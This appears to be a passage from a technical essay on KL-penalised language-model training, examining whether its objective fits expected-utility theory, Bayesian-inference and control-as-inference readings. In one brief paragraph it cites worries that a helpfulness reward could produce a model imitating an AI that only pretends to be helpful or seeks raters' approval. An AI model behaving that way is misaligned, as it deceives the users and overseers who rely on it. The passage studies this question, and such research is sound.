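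For the penalised objective, the local utility function at a policy π′ is the policy-dependent reward r_π′, apart from a constant. The size of the error is easy to calculate. Adding and subtracting β·log π′(x) inside J gives, for any other policy π,

J(π) = E[r_π′(x)] − β·KL(π‖π′),

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from π. The fixed reward overstates the score by exactly β times the divergence between the new policy and the one at which the reward was computed.

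This error is tiny for small steps. In the A/B case, starting from the reference, the local utilities of A and B are 1 and 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.51 raises expected local utility to 0.51 and J to 0.5098. At a probability of 0.6, they are 0.600 and 0.580. At certainty, they are 1 and 0.307, and the local utility function is no longer a useful guide.

Local utilities give a limited sense in which a penalised agent has preferences over outputs. At any policy that might emit every output, they show whether the agent would gain by shifting a little probability from B to A. It would gain when A has probability 0.5 but not when A has probability 0.9, even though nothing about A or B has changed. The agent therefore has no constant ranking of A and B. In contrast, someone who violates independence when choosing between gambles for money can still prefer more money to less throughout,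 though their attitude to risk may vary from one gamble to the next. J also stops being smooth at policies that never emit some output, where the local utility of the missing output would be infinite. This means Machina's approximation fails at the deterministic policies that an expected-utility maximiser could always choose.

### Making the policy part of the outcome

The value of an output varies only because its description leaves out how the agent chose it. One could therefore treat "A, emitted with probability 0.731" and "A, emitted for certain" as different outcomes and give each a fixed value. Sen (1997) provides a precedent in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, arguing that preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. Sen calls a description that includes the process a comprehensive outcome, and one that covers only the final result a culmination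 outcome.

An earlier example of Sen's shows why this can matter. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are described only as fruit, but they are consistent if the description includes whether the guest took the fruit politely or greedily.

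Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism is closer to the penalised case. A social planner has one indivisible good and two people who want it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* gives the planner a choice between letting a coin decide who gets the good and giving it to person 1 however the coin lands. A planner who cares equally about both people may be indifferent about which of them has the good and still strictly prefer the coin, because it gives each a fair chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak versions of this concern for fair chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

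Diamond's planner ranks the options just as the penalised agent does in the equal-reward example. The usual way to reconcile the planner with expected utility is to treat "person 1 gets the good after a fair draw" as a better outcome than "person 1 gets the good because the planner decided so". *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds some truth in this reply, but notes that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether any redescription avoids contradiction.

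The penalised agent's redescribed outcomes are pairs (x, π) of an output and the policy that produced it. The objective is then the expectation of a fixed utility function on these pairs, and several such functions work. One is the policy-dependent reward, u(x, π) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π0(x)). Another subtracts the same average penalty for every output, u(x, π) = r(x) − β·KL(π‖π0). Both have expected value J(π) under every policy, but they assign different values to individual outcomes. At π* in the A/B case, the policy-dependent reward is 0.620 for both outputs, so the agent is indifferent between them. With the average penalty, A is worth 0.889 and B is worth −0.111, so the agent is better off when A appears.

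The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes utility unique apart from its zero and unit, but it requires preferences over all lotteries, and most of those lotteries are impossible here. Comparing the two pairs at π* would require asking how much the agent would give up to obtain "A, emitted with probability 0.731" for certain. No policy can produce that outcome for certain, because a policy that emits A with probability 0.731 emits B the rest of the time. The agent's choices among policies therefore cannot reveal which utility function is right.

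### Why some redescriptions must be off limits

Including the policy in the outcome is a problem because any agent that ranks policies numerically then counts as maximising expected utility. Let V(π) be any numerical ranking of policies, and define u(x, π) = V(π). The expected utility of each policy is then V(π). Even an agent that ranks policies only by how close the probability of A is to 0.37, regardless of what A is or does, maximises expected utility on this description.

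The agent also satisfies independence trivially, because nothing it could choose would violate the axiom. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide between following π and following π′, the policy it follows is the average of the two, so its outcomes carry the label of the average policy. An even mixture of the original lotteries would contain outcomes labelled π and outcomes labelled π′, and no policy produces that. Independence therefore never constrains how the agent ranks a mixture it can choose against the policies that make it up.

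John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) raised this problem for decision theory as a whole. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the argument. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle. He explains that staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two different outcomes, one when the alternative is Rome and another when it is mountaineering.

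The same move would remove any cycle. Broome concludes that if agents may divide outcomes as they like, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses the same worry that redescription can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

Broome offers two possible limits. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the requirement of indifference, one may distinguish outcomes freely but must be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. Both limits lead to the same result for the penalised agent. The redescription is legitimate if the probability with which an agent emitted A is a good reason to value A differently. Otherwise, A must have a single utility, and J violates independence.

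On the view that Mamou calls moderate Humeanism, rationality cannot judge reasons like this, and any consistent preferences are acceptable. James Dreier tries to rescue that view by asking whether the agent cares about the distinction. To pass this test, Maurice would have to prefer "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, even though no real choice offers those two options together. Mamou objects that someone may fail the test despite having a sensible reason for the same cycle, because that reason depends on a different pair of options. Someone else may pass by having the preference that Dreier requires, even though it isn't the reason for the cycle.

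Mamou's own answer is that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given and assumes that it captures everything relevant to the agent. A separate theory would be needed to determine which descriptions are legitimate. Philip Pettit similarly argues that decision theory needs an outside account of when two outcomes are the same, and would base it on the properties that people care about. On either view, showing that a penalised agent has preferences over outcomes requires finding something about the policy that matters to the agent, not just writing its objective as an expectation over pairs.

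Fairness is a plausible reason to randomize in Diamond's case because the loser has a complaint if there was no draw. No one seems to have a similar complaint when a language model always uses the same one of two equally good wordings. Variety is a more plausible reason there. Suppose two readers each receive an independent draw from the same policy in the A/B case, and the value of the pair of texts is their average reward, minus 1.08 if both readers get the same text. The best policy then emits A with probability 0.731.

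This agent's preference over outcomes satisfies the axioms, since each outcome is a pair of texts with a fixed utility. The agent randomises only because neither draw can depend on the other. If it could coordinate the draws, it would send A to one reader and B to the other, for a value of 0.5 instead of 0.08. Preferring varied texts is therefore different from preferring randomness. The KL penalty is the same whether the model has two readers or one, and one output can't give a single reader a varied set of texts. Someone who wants variety across several outputs can reward it directly, but that reward will generally not be a KL penalty.

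### Divergence as the cost of a decision

A more promising reason to value outcomes differently is that some policies take more resources to carry out. If moving away from the reference uses up energy or time, that use is a consequence like any other, and an agent that counts it is not attaching value to a bare probability. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) starts from the premise that any decision-maker is a physical system, so processing information always involves a physical process that uses resources.

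Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a single gas molecule in a box. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the box's volume fixes −log p units of information, and at constant temperature the work required is proportional to that amount. Always emitting A when the reference is a fair coin corresponds to confining the molecule to half the box. Ortega and Braun apply the same formula, with more work per unit of information, to coins, doors and trains, which can also store information by being in one of two positions.

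They also derive the logarithm without any physics. Suppose the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities meets three conditions:

- It depends only on the probability of the narrower set given the wider one.
- Narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as doing it in one.
- Reaching a less probable set costs more.

Probabilities multiply over successive stages while penalties add, so the penalty for making an event of probability p certain must be −β·log p, for some positive constant β. The penalty for making an output x certain is therefore −β·log π0(x), and the penalty for raising its probability to π(x) is β·log(π(x)/π0(x)). Averaging this over outputs drawn from π gives the KL penalty.

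On this account, an outcome consists of an output and a penalty, and the agent's utility is the reward minus the penalty. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) likewise observes in passing that preferences over random policies are generally not linear in mixtures unless the consequences include informational effort.

Including the bill in the outcome is less arbitrary than including the policy, because a bill can vary independently of the policy that caused it. Someone could offer the agent a choice between A with a bill of 0.2 and B with no bill. The independence axiom applies to lotteries over such combinations, and an agent could violate it. The claim that the agent is paying a bill can also be tested. If someone else offered to pay it, or if a more efficient machine halved it, the agent should move closer to always emitting the best output.

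For this reading to hold, the resource must be real, the amount used must vary with the divergence, and the agent's goals must give it a reason to use less of it. The first condition is the easiest to meet. A person comparing insurance policies spends time and attention that could go to something else, and choosing out of habit saves both. Whether the effort grows with the logarithm of a probability ratio, as the second condition requires, is an empirical question.

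The second condition raises a problem even in the A/B case. At π*, the penalty is 0.380 for emitting A but −0.620 for emitting B, because B has become less likely than it was under the reference. If the penalty represents energy use, the negative value means that emitting B returns energy. An expanding gas can return energy, but a computer does not get electricity back when it emits B. Applying the average penalty of 0.111 to every output avoids the negative value, but the penalty then represents the energy used to prepare the policy rather than to produce a particular output.

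Ortega and Braun also describe a search in which the agent does not weigh effort against reward. They point out that it would be paradoxical for a bounded agent to solve for the best trade-off between the two, since that problem is harder than the original one. They instead propose an agent that can't reason about its own limits. It draws options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. An observer who cannot see the draws can still describe the agent's choices with a probability distribution.

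In the A/B case, an agent that draws twice from the reference and keeps the better output gets A with probability 0.75, close to the penalised agent's 0.731. Ortega and Braun prove that the distribution of the best of α draws approaches a tilted distribution whose penalty coefficient is 1/α. The error bound shrinks exponentially as α grows, but both distributions then concentrate on the best option, so the theorem is less informative about agents that draw only a few times.

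This second account changes the agent's preference to an ordinary one over outcomes. The agent wants the output with the highest reward and randomises only because its search is limited. The KL penalty is then part of an observer's description of how far the agent falls short, rather than part of the agent's own preferences.

### Who pays when a language model diverges

A language model runs the same network to produce each token, so the amount of computation is essentially the same whether the probability of A stays at 0.5 or training moves it to 0.731 or 1. The reference model usually has the same architecture as the trained one, so departing from it takes no extra computation when the trained model generates a token.

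Longer answers use more computation, but they do not necessarily incur a larger penalty. A model that copies the reference model for ten thousand tokens incurs no penalty despite using a lot of computation, while a three-word answer that the reference model would almost never give incurs a large penalty and uses very little. Calculating the penalty also adds computation to training, because developers have to run the reference model to find π0(x).

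Training the model to depart from the reference also takes computation, but developers do this once, and the model can then produce any number of outputs without further training. The amount of computation depends on the data, the size of each update and the training method, so it can differ greatly between two models with the same divergence.

Repeated sampling comes closest to Ortega and Braun's account of search. A developer can leave the reference model unchanged, draw many texts and keep the one with the highest reward. Each draw takes compute, but the total does not grow in proportion to the divergence. If the reference emits A once in a thousand draws, finding it takes a thousand draws on average, and always emitting A has a divergence of 6.9 nats. If the reference emits A once in a million draws, finding it takes a thousand times as many draws, but the divergence, and with it the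 penalty, only doubles, to 13.8 nats.

Ortega and Braun also consider a fixed charge per draw. In their example with ten possible values and a charge of 0.02 per draw, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. This charge depends on the number of draws, which is an ordinary consequence, and the calculation needs no KL penalty. They leave the relation between their information costs and the time and memory that algorithms use to future work.

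The way the penalty coefficient β is set is further evidence that the penalty does not measure physical resources used. In the molecule example, temperature determines the amount of work per unit of information. For a language model, developers try different values of β and choose one that produces a good model. β and the efficiency of the hardware can each change without affecting the other.

Developers have other reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some variety in what the model tries during training, and it slows the drift towards texts on which the reward model may be unreliable. These benefits depend on the whole course of training. They explain why a developer would want a penalised objective, but they do not mean that the finished model loses something each time it picks A with probability 0.8 instead of 0.731.

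Reading the penalty as a computing cost would fit better if the agent had to buy its own computing time from a limited budget. Spending more on one decision would then leave less for the next, so the agent would have a reason to act on its defaults when little was at stake. But its designer could then put the price of the computing time directly into the reward, and the divergence would matter only as far as it predicted that price.

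## Checking the Bayesian-inference reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that developers who train a language model with a KL penalty are updating a probability distribution on evidence, much as a doctor updates the probability of a disease after a test. The reference policy π0 is the distribution before the evidence, and the tilted policy π* is the distribution afterwards. A doctor who puts the probability of a disease at 0.731 does not want patients to have it 73.1% of the time. If the analogy holds, the KL penalty may not express any preference of the agent's, and a model that emits A with probability 0.731 need not prefer that probability.

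### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior. The tilted policy has this form, with π0 as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood.

A likelihood has to be the probability of something, so Korbak and colleagues introduce an event O, which means roughly that the model has behaved optimally, and define p(O|x) = exp(r(x)/β). They take this step from control as inference, a framework for planning problems in general that Levine (2018) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. No probability can exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this and leaves π* unchanged. In the A/B case with β = 1, the rewards become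 0 for A and −1 for B.

| Output | Prior | Probability of O given the output | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.269 |

The products sum to 0.684, which is the overall probability of O. Dividing each product by this total gives the same probabilities as the penalised agent's best policy.

The penalised objective J appears when one tries to approximate this posterior. For any policy π,

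log p(O) = log Σ π(x)·[π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/π(x)] ≥ Σ π(x)·[r(x)/β + log(π0(x)/π(x))] = J(π)/β.

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), the policy's divergence from the posterior. J is therefore a constant minus β times this divergence, as we found when deriving the best policy.

Statisticians use this bound when a posterior is too complicated to compute. They choose a manageable family of distributions and look for the member that brings the bound closest to log p(O). This method is called variational inference. For a language model, the family consists of the distributions the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues conclude that training on J is variational inference, and that J includes the penalty because it turns expected reward into a measure of distance from a target.

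### Evidence from other training methods

Korbak and colleagues support this reading by comparing training methods. Maximising reward alone leads to collapse in practice as well as in theory, and they cite reports of repetitive or less fluent text in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration would not prevent this collapse. They accept that someone who wants a summary may care only about the single best one, but point out that a full distribution also lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

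Other methods minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning. Generative Distributional Control minimises KL(π*‖π), which reverses the order of the distributions in J's divergence. This divergence averages over outputs from the target instead of the model, so minimising it does not maximise an expected reward under the model's own policy. Korbak and colleagues report that the method performs comparably to KL-penalised training. They call this a double dissociation, because reward maximisation fails without divergence minimisation, which itself works without reward maximisation. They infer that KL-penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence.

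Fan (2026) gives a newer example in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. A developer samples outputs from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. In the A/B case, the sample contains equal numbers of As and Bs. Each A has a weight of 2.718 and each B a weight of 1, so a model that fits the weighted sample emits A with probability 0.731. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, this method performed about as well as standard baselines.

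These comparisons are good evidence that π* is a sensible target, but weaker evidence about preferences, since all these methods lead to π* if the network can represent it. The methods should work equally well whether π* is a posterior or the policy an agent likes best.

The methods rank imperfect policies differently. In the A/B case, always emitting A has a J score of 0.307 and emitting A one time in five has a score of 0.007, so the penalised agent prefers always emitting A. The divergence in Generative Distributional Control reverses this ranking, because it is infinite for always emitting A, which rules out B, and 0.654 for emitting A one time in five. Bayes' rule gives π* but does not determine which ranking is right, which an account of the agent's preferences would have to do.

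### What the designer specifies

If training is inference, a developer must decide which distribution the model should follow and, separately, how to train the model to follow it. Korbak and colleagues compare these decisions to modelling and inference in probabilistic programming. Separating them helps to diagnose failures, since a model may behave badly because the developer chose the wrong distribution or because training did not bring the model close enough to the right one.

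Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If the model must never curse, the developer can set the probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This is ordinary conditioning on an event that anyone can check by reading the text. The resulting distribution is also the tilted policy for a reward of 0 for clean texts and minus infinity for the rest. β has no effect here, because dividing zero or minus infinity by β changes nothing.

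The developer can then train a new model or keep the old one and filter its outputs. In the A/B case, a filter could draw from the reference, accept every A, and accept each B with probability 0.368. A would make up 73.1% of the accepted outputs, and the filter would need about 1.46 draws per accepted output. Nothing in this system compares policies or trades reward against a penalty, yet its outputs have the same probabilities as the penalised agent's. So producing π* does not show that a system has J as its objective.

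Developers even use tilted distributions to find outputs they want to eliminate. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find a first model's worst outputs, then train the first model to avoid what the second finds. The second model's target distribution is proportional to the first model's probabilities times exp(−r/β), which in the A/B case would make it emit B with probability 0.731. In a test with a small language model that wrote only two tokens at a time, standard reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then made little progress. The new method kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues note that KL-penalised training is one way to produce the second model. Inferring the developer's preferences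 from that model's behaviour would give the opposite of what the developer wants.

### A predictor or a decision-maker

Some alignment researchers deny that collapse is a problem. They argue that if one output is best given everything the model knows, the model should choose it every time. Repeated attempts can be useful without randomness, too. A model that remembers its earlier attempts can look for the best answer given that those attempts failed, and this will usually be a different answer each time. Randomness does help when a model without memory runs several times in parallel, as with the two readers earlier, but staying close to web text is an indirect way to get variety.

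These critics see the penalty as only an aid to optimisation, which a developer with a perfect reward and a perfect optimiser would not need. If they are right, the penalised objective is a precaution used during training, and the ideal result is an ordinary reward maximiser.

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues want the penalty for a different reason. They hope to use language models as predictors, which estimate what text would appear under given conditions, because they expect a predictor to be safer than an agent with its own goals. Reinforcement learning could then be a flexible way to state the conditions. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is their name for the claim that a model trained on human feedback is well described as the original predictor plus some condition. If Korbak's result holds in practice, a KL penalty would help make that hypothesis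 true.

Even then, it can be hard to tell which condition the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness might produce a model that predicts the text of a very helpful AI, or one that predicts the text of an AI pretending to be helpful. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, rewarding images that people find beautiful could teach the model to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict someone who wants the rater's approval.

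They also discuss a reward of 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, and treat maximising it as equivalent to conditioning on a cat being there. This is right only in the limit as β approaches zero, where the tilted policy approaches the reference distribution conditioned on a cat, and every kind of cat image keeps its relative frequency. If the reference model shows a cat in one image out of ten, the tilted policy shows one with probability 0.232 at β = 1 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. But with no penalty at all, a model that always shows the same cat also gets the maximum reward.

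The disagreement is partly about what a language model is for. People who want a system to act in the world have only instrumental reasons to keep it close to its original distribution, while those who want a source of knowledge, or a forecast of what people would write, have a reason to preserve that distribution for its own sake. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which use is right.

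### How literal the update is

The developer defines the event O by a formula and then assumes that it happened, rather than observing it as one would observe evidence in ordinary Bayesian inference. Levine concedes that this definition may at first seem a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", and points out that one can drop O and multiply the prior by exp(r/β) directly. The calculation is the same either way, so O adds terminology but no information.

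O also cannot mean that the output is the best one available. In the A/B case, the agent knows that A has the higher reward, so the probability that A is best is 1. But the posterior gives B a probability of 0.269.

β is a further difficulty because no observation determines it. Seeing O twice, independently, would square the likelihood, which has the same effect as halving β. In the A/B case it would raise the probability of A from 0.731 to 0.881. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing how many times to count the same imaginary observation. Hubinger and colleagues describe training without a penalty as an infinite update, in which the observation counts as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments that they cite, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the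 square root of the divergence from the original model.

The update can be literal if the reward measures a probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose a rater would find text A inoffensive with probability 0.9 and text B with probability 0.3, and the reference policy emits them equally often. With β = 1, the tilted policy emits A with probability 0.75, which is the probability that a text drawn from the reference policy is A given that the rater found it inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.9, as if two independent raters had approved the text. Changing β therefore changes the condition, so a developer who adjusts it to get better results is no longer conditioning on one rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards from the logarithms of human probability estimates so that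 developers have a better idea of which condition they are imposing.

Ortega works out what a literal update requires in general. Suppose a single joint distribution P covers both the output x and a signal z, such as a rater's verdict. The reference π0(x) is P(x), and the tilted policy must be P(x|z). The quantity

i(x;z) = log(P(x|z)/P(x))

is the pointwise mutual information between x and z. It is positive if learning z makes x more likely and negative if it makes x less likely. Setting P(x|z) equal to π*(x) gives, for a single decision,

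r(x)/β − log Z = i(x;z).

The reward must therefore equal β times the pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. Probabilities must also sum to one after the update, which gives the normalisation condition

log Σ P(x)·exp(i(x;z)) = 0.

In the A/B case, i is 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B. Their exponentials are 1.462 and 0.538, which average to 1, so the condition holds.

Any single reward can pass this test, because subtracting β·log Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and one can then always construct a signal with the right likelihoods. The test is stricter when there are several signals. Under one joint distribution, the posteriors for all possible values of z, weighted by how often each value occurs, must average to the prior. If the prior probability of A is 0.5, the rater approves half the time, and approval raises the probability of A to 0.731, then disapproval must lower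 it to 0.269. Two rewards that both favour A therefore cannot correspond to the only two verdicts a rater could give. β also cannot vary while the reward and the joint distribution stay fixed, because the joint distribution gives only one P(x|z).

Ortega shows that such posteriors also leave the absolute level of reward undetermined. Rewards of 101 and 100 for A and B give the same posterior as rewards of 1 and 0. This matters when the agent chooses between situations. In the earlier left/right example, the agent needed the value of the A/B choice, 0.620, which it could not have computed from the probabilities of A and B alone.

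If the update is true conditioning, the rewards also have a different meaning. In expected-utility theory, an agent's beliefs and utilities can vary independently. Here the apparent payoffs measure evidence, and a higher payoff for A means that the signal is stronger evidence for A. This supports the comparison with the doctor, who assigns a disease a higher probability after a positive test without liking the disease. But the penalised objective is still not an expected utility. Ortega's remark about mixtures applies even in this case, because an exact posterior is still the single best policy under J and so scores higher under J than either of the sure outputs it mixes.

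### Conditioning in a random environment

When a language model writes a text without interruption, each token determines the next state, so conditioning gives the same policy as maximising J. If the model also queries a search engine or talks to a person, part of what happens is outside its control, so conditioning and maximising J can give very different policies.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 2 and a gamble that pays 4 or −1 with equal chance. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and β = 1. An agent that maximises J uses the gamble's average reward of 1.5, as in the soft-value recursion. It gambles with probability

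exp(1.5)/(exp(1.5) + exp(2)) = 0.38.

Exact conditioning instead multiplies the probability of each complete trajectory by the exponential of its reward. Winning the gamble has prior probability 0.25 and weight 0.25·exp(4) = 13.65. Losing it has weight 0.25·exp(−1) = 0.09, and the safe action has weight 0.5·exp(2) = 3.69. The gamble's two trajectories have 79% of the total weight, so an agent that samples its action from this posterior gambles with probability 0.79.

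| Rule | Value it gives the gamble | Probability of gambling | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference | Not used | 0.50 | 1.750 | 1.750 |
| KL control | 1.500 | 0.38 | 1.811 | 1.781 |
| Exact conditioning | 3.314 | 0.79 | 1.606 | 1.429 |

Exact conditioning does worse than copying the reference policy, on both average reward and the penalised objective, because conditioning on O changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of the agent's actions. Given O and the choice to gamble, the posterior probability of winning is 0.993, so the agent acts as if the coin will almost certainly land in its favour even though the coin is fair.

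Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking and warns that it can have disastrous results. Conditioning in effect lets the agent change the environment, subject only to a penalty for changing it too much. Levine instead fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values and looks for the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest to the posterior. This restores the ordinary average over chance events and leads back to KL control. In the safe/gamble case, the closest achievable distribution is still 1.078 nats from the posterior, because no policy can improve the coin's odds.

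The remedy is a form of variational inference in which someone must specify which probabilities the agent can change and which it must take as given. This crucial assumption does not come from Bayes' rule, because conditioning treats an action and a coin toss in the same way. When the environment is stochastic, the inference reading therefore needs the distinction between choice and chance from decision theory.

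### Sampling the posterior without training

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the inference reading to commercial language models that outsiders can use but cannot retrain. The method leaves the language model unchanged and runs 15 copies of an agent on the same task in parallel. At certain points, a smaller model estimates how well each run is likely to go, and the method discards weak runs and duplicates strong ones. As the number of runs grows, the distribution of surviving trajectories approaches the tilted distribution.

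On simulated science tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.090 on average with a single run, 0.533 with the best of 15 independent runs, and 0.597 with the new method. On a shopping task, the scores were 0.171, 0.519 and 0.543. On a crafting task, the new method scored 0.790, below the 0.889 for the best of 15 runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at crafting that pruning sometimes removed successful runs. When both methods used the same small model, the new method outperformed KL-penalised reinforcement learning on the science tasks with 25 trajectories.

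These experiments make it harder to attribute a preference for π* to the language model. The model supplies the same proposals as before, and any pressure towards higher reward comes from the procedure around it. Hwang and colleagues also depart from pure sampling at the last step by usually keeping the trajectory with the highest reward, since a user who wants to buy something needs one good result rather than a representative draw from a posterior.

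They treat the environment's responses as part of the prior, so their mathematics matches exact conditioning rather than KL control when those responses are random. This can be reasonable in a simulator, where unlucky runs do no harm and the user can discard them. In the safe/gamble case, the reference wins the gamble in a quarter of its runs, so the probability that at least one of 15 independent runs wins is 0.987. If every run spent real money, though, the user would also pay for the losing runs, and exact conditioning would be too optimistic.

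### The probability that an action is best

So far the agent has known each action's average reward. An agent that is still learning could more naturally use Bayesian inference to work out which action is best. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the posterior in control as inference does not do this, even though the framework is described in terms of optimality.

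Their simplest example has one action with an unknown reward. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either 2 or −2 every time, and all other actions give slightly less than 1. If both possibilities for action 2 are equally likely and there are enough rounds left, a sensible agent tries it once. It then keeps choosing action 2 if the reward was 2, or switches to action 1 for good if it was −2.

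Action 2 has a probability of one half of being best, but its expected reward is 0, and control as inference gives more probability to actions with higher expected reward. With ten actions, a uniform reference and β = 1, the tilted policy chooses action 2 3.9% of the time. Adding more actions with a reward of nearly 1 lowers this percentage, even though those actions give the agent no reason to explore action 2 less.

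O'Donoghue and colleagues measure how much less reward an agent earns, on average, than one that knew the answer from the start. The best possible strategy earns 1.5 less, and Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is best, earns 2 less. For an agent that uses control as inference, the loss grows in proportion to the number of actions even with the most favourable β, and usually exponentially.

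The same weakness appeared in a larger test, where an agent had to move right at every step across a grid to find a single reward. Thompson sampling performed well on large grids, but the control-as-inference method did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues repaired the method by adding a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried and by changing β on a schedule. They stress that the unrepaired methods can work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) similarly concludes that earlier approximations can be arbitrarily poor and do not perform genuine statistical inference. It derives a tractable alternative from the actual posterior probability that each state and action is optimal.

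Thompson sampling also randomises, but for a reason consistent with expected-utility theory. The agent aims for reward over many rounds and randomises while it is unsure which action gives more reward. Once it knows that A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, it always chooses A. The penalised agent in the A/B case already knows the rewards and still chooses B more than a quarter of the time.

### Whether inference answers the coherence question

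The inference reading mostly doesn't address the coherence question. It explains why a designer might want a model to follow π*, and it shows that a system can do so without ranking policies. But coherence arguments are about choices among options, and a posterior is a single distribution. It doesn't determine how a system would choose between two policies that both differ from π* unless we add a measure of distance. If we use the divergence in J, we get back the original ranking, which violates independence.

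Calling the behaviour inference also doesn't protect the system from a sure loss. If a filter and a penalised agent respond to every offer with the same probabilities, they will on average make the same trades at the same profit or loss.

The Bayesian-inference reading gives a fuller answer in one case. Suppose the original model predicts what people write, and half the writers it has learned about would always choose A while the other half would always choose B. Conditioning on the right evidence raises the share of A-writers to 0.731. No writer wants to randomise, and each could have preferences that satisfy every axiom. The 0.731 is a forecast of which writer's text will appear, not a preference, so the independence axiom does not apply to it.

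This answer holds only if the reference predicts something and training preserves that prediction, as the conditioning hypothesis assumes. It also covers only the writers' preferences, not the deployed system's. Within one conversation, the earlier text can reveal which writer the model is predicting, so its later choices may be consistent. But if each offer starts a new conversation, the system may choose as an A-writer the first time and as a B-writer the next.

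## Separating the environment's chance from the agent's choice

Exact conditioning did badly in the safe/gamble case because it treated the environment's coin like one of the agent's own actions. Separating the two also suggests a defence of the penalised agent. The environment picks what happens next at a chance node, while the agent picks at a choice node. If the independence axiom should apply only at chance nodes, an agent may not be irrational to violate it by mixing its own outputs.

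### Coins the agent does not toss

A KL-penalised agent already satisfies independence at chance nodes. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent, which follows one policy on heads and another on tails. The penalty compares the agent's probabilities with the reference's in the agent's current situation, so it applies separately after heads and after tails. The overall score is the average of the two policies' scores. The extra term βD appears only when the agent itself randomises between the two policies.

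The A/B case with β = 1 shows the difference for the mixtures that earlier reversed the agent's preference:

| Lottery | Score alone | Agent mixes it evenly with "always B" | Environment mixes it evenly with "always B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.307 | 0.500 | −0.193 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.500 | 0.119 | −0.097 |

When the environment does the mixing, the agent still prefers the second lottery.

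Language models involve both kinds of randomness. A random digit in the prompt comes from the environment, while the sampling of each token counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model always answers A after an even digit and B after an odd one, while the reference gives each answer half the time, whatever the digit. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the model from the reference, but the KL penalty is 0.693β on every answer.

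The environment's lotteries are over situations, and the utility of a situation is its soft value. An even chance of facing the A/B choice or receiving a sure 0.7 is therefore worth the average of 0.620 and 0.7, which is 0.660. What a choice is worth to the agent can also be measured by an equivalent lottery. The agent is indifferent between making the A/B choice itself and having the environment impose A with probability 0.620 and B otherwise.

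### Axioms for chance and for choice

Pitis builds a set of axioms on this distinction. They start from plans that never randomise, so that all uncertainty comes from the environment. A plan may depend on the whole history, and nature may pick the plan by lottery before the agent begins. Two axioms cover these lotteries:

- Expected utility: preferences over lotteries of plans satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
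- Dynamic consistency: if two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one whose continuation has the higher average value.

Together, these assumptions imply that the value of a plan is the reward for its first action plus the discounted average value of what follows. They do not determine the value of a policy that randomises, which lets Pitis include a bonus. An additional assumption connects the two parts of the theory: when an action leads to a state where the agent will choose again, its value is still an ordinary average over the environment's transitions.

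The remaining axioms apply at choice nodes, where the agent chooses from a menu of actions with known values. IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives.

- Policy IIA: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
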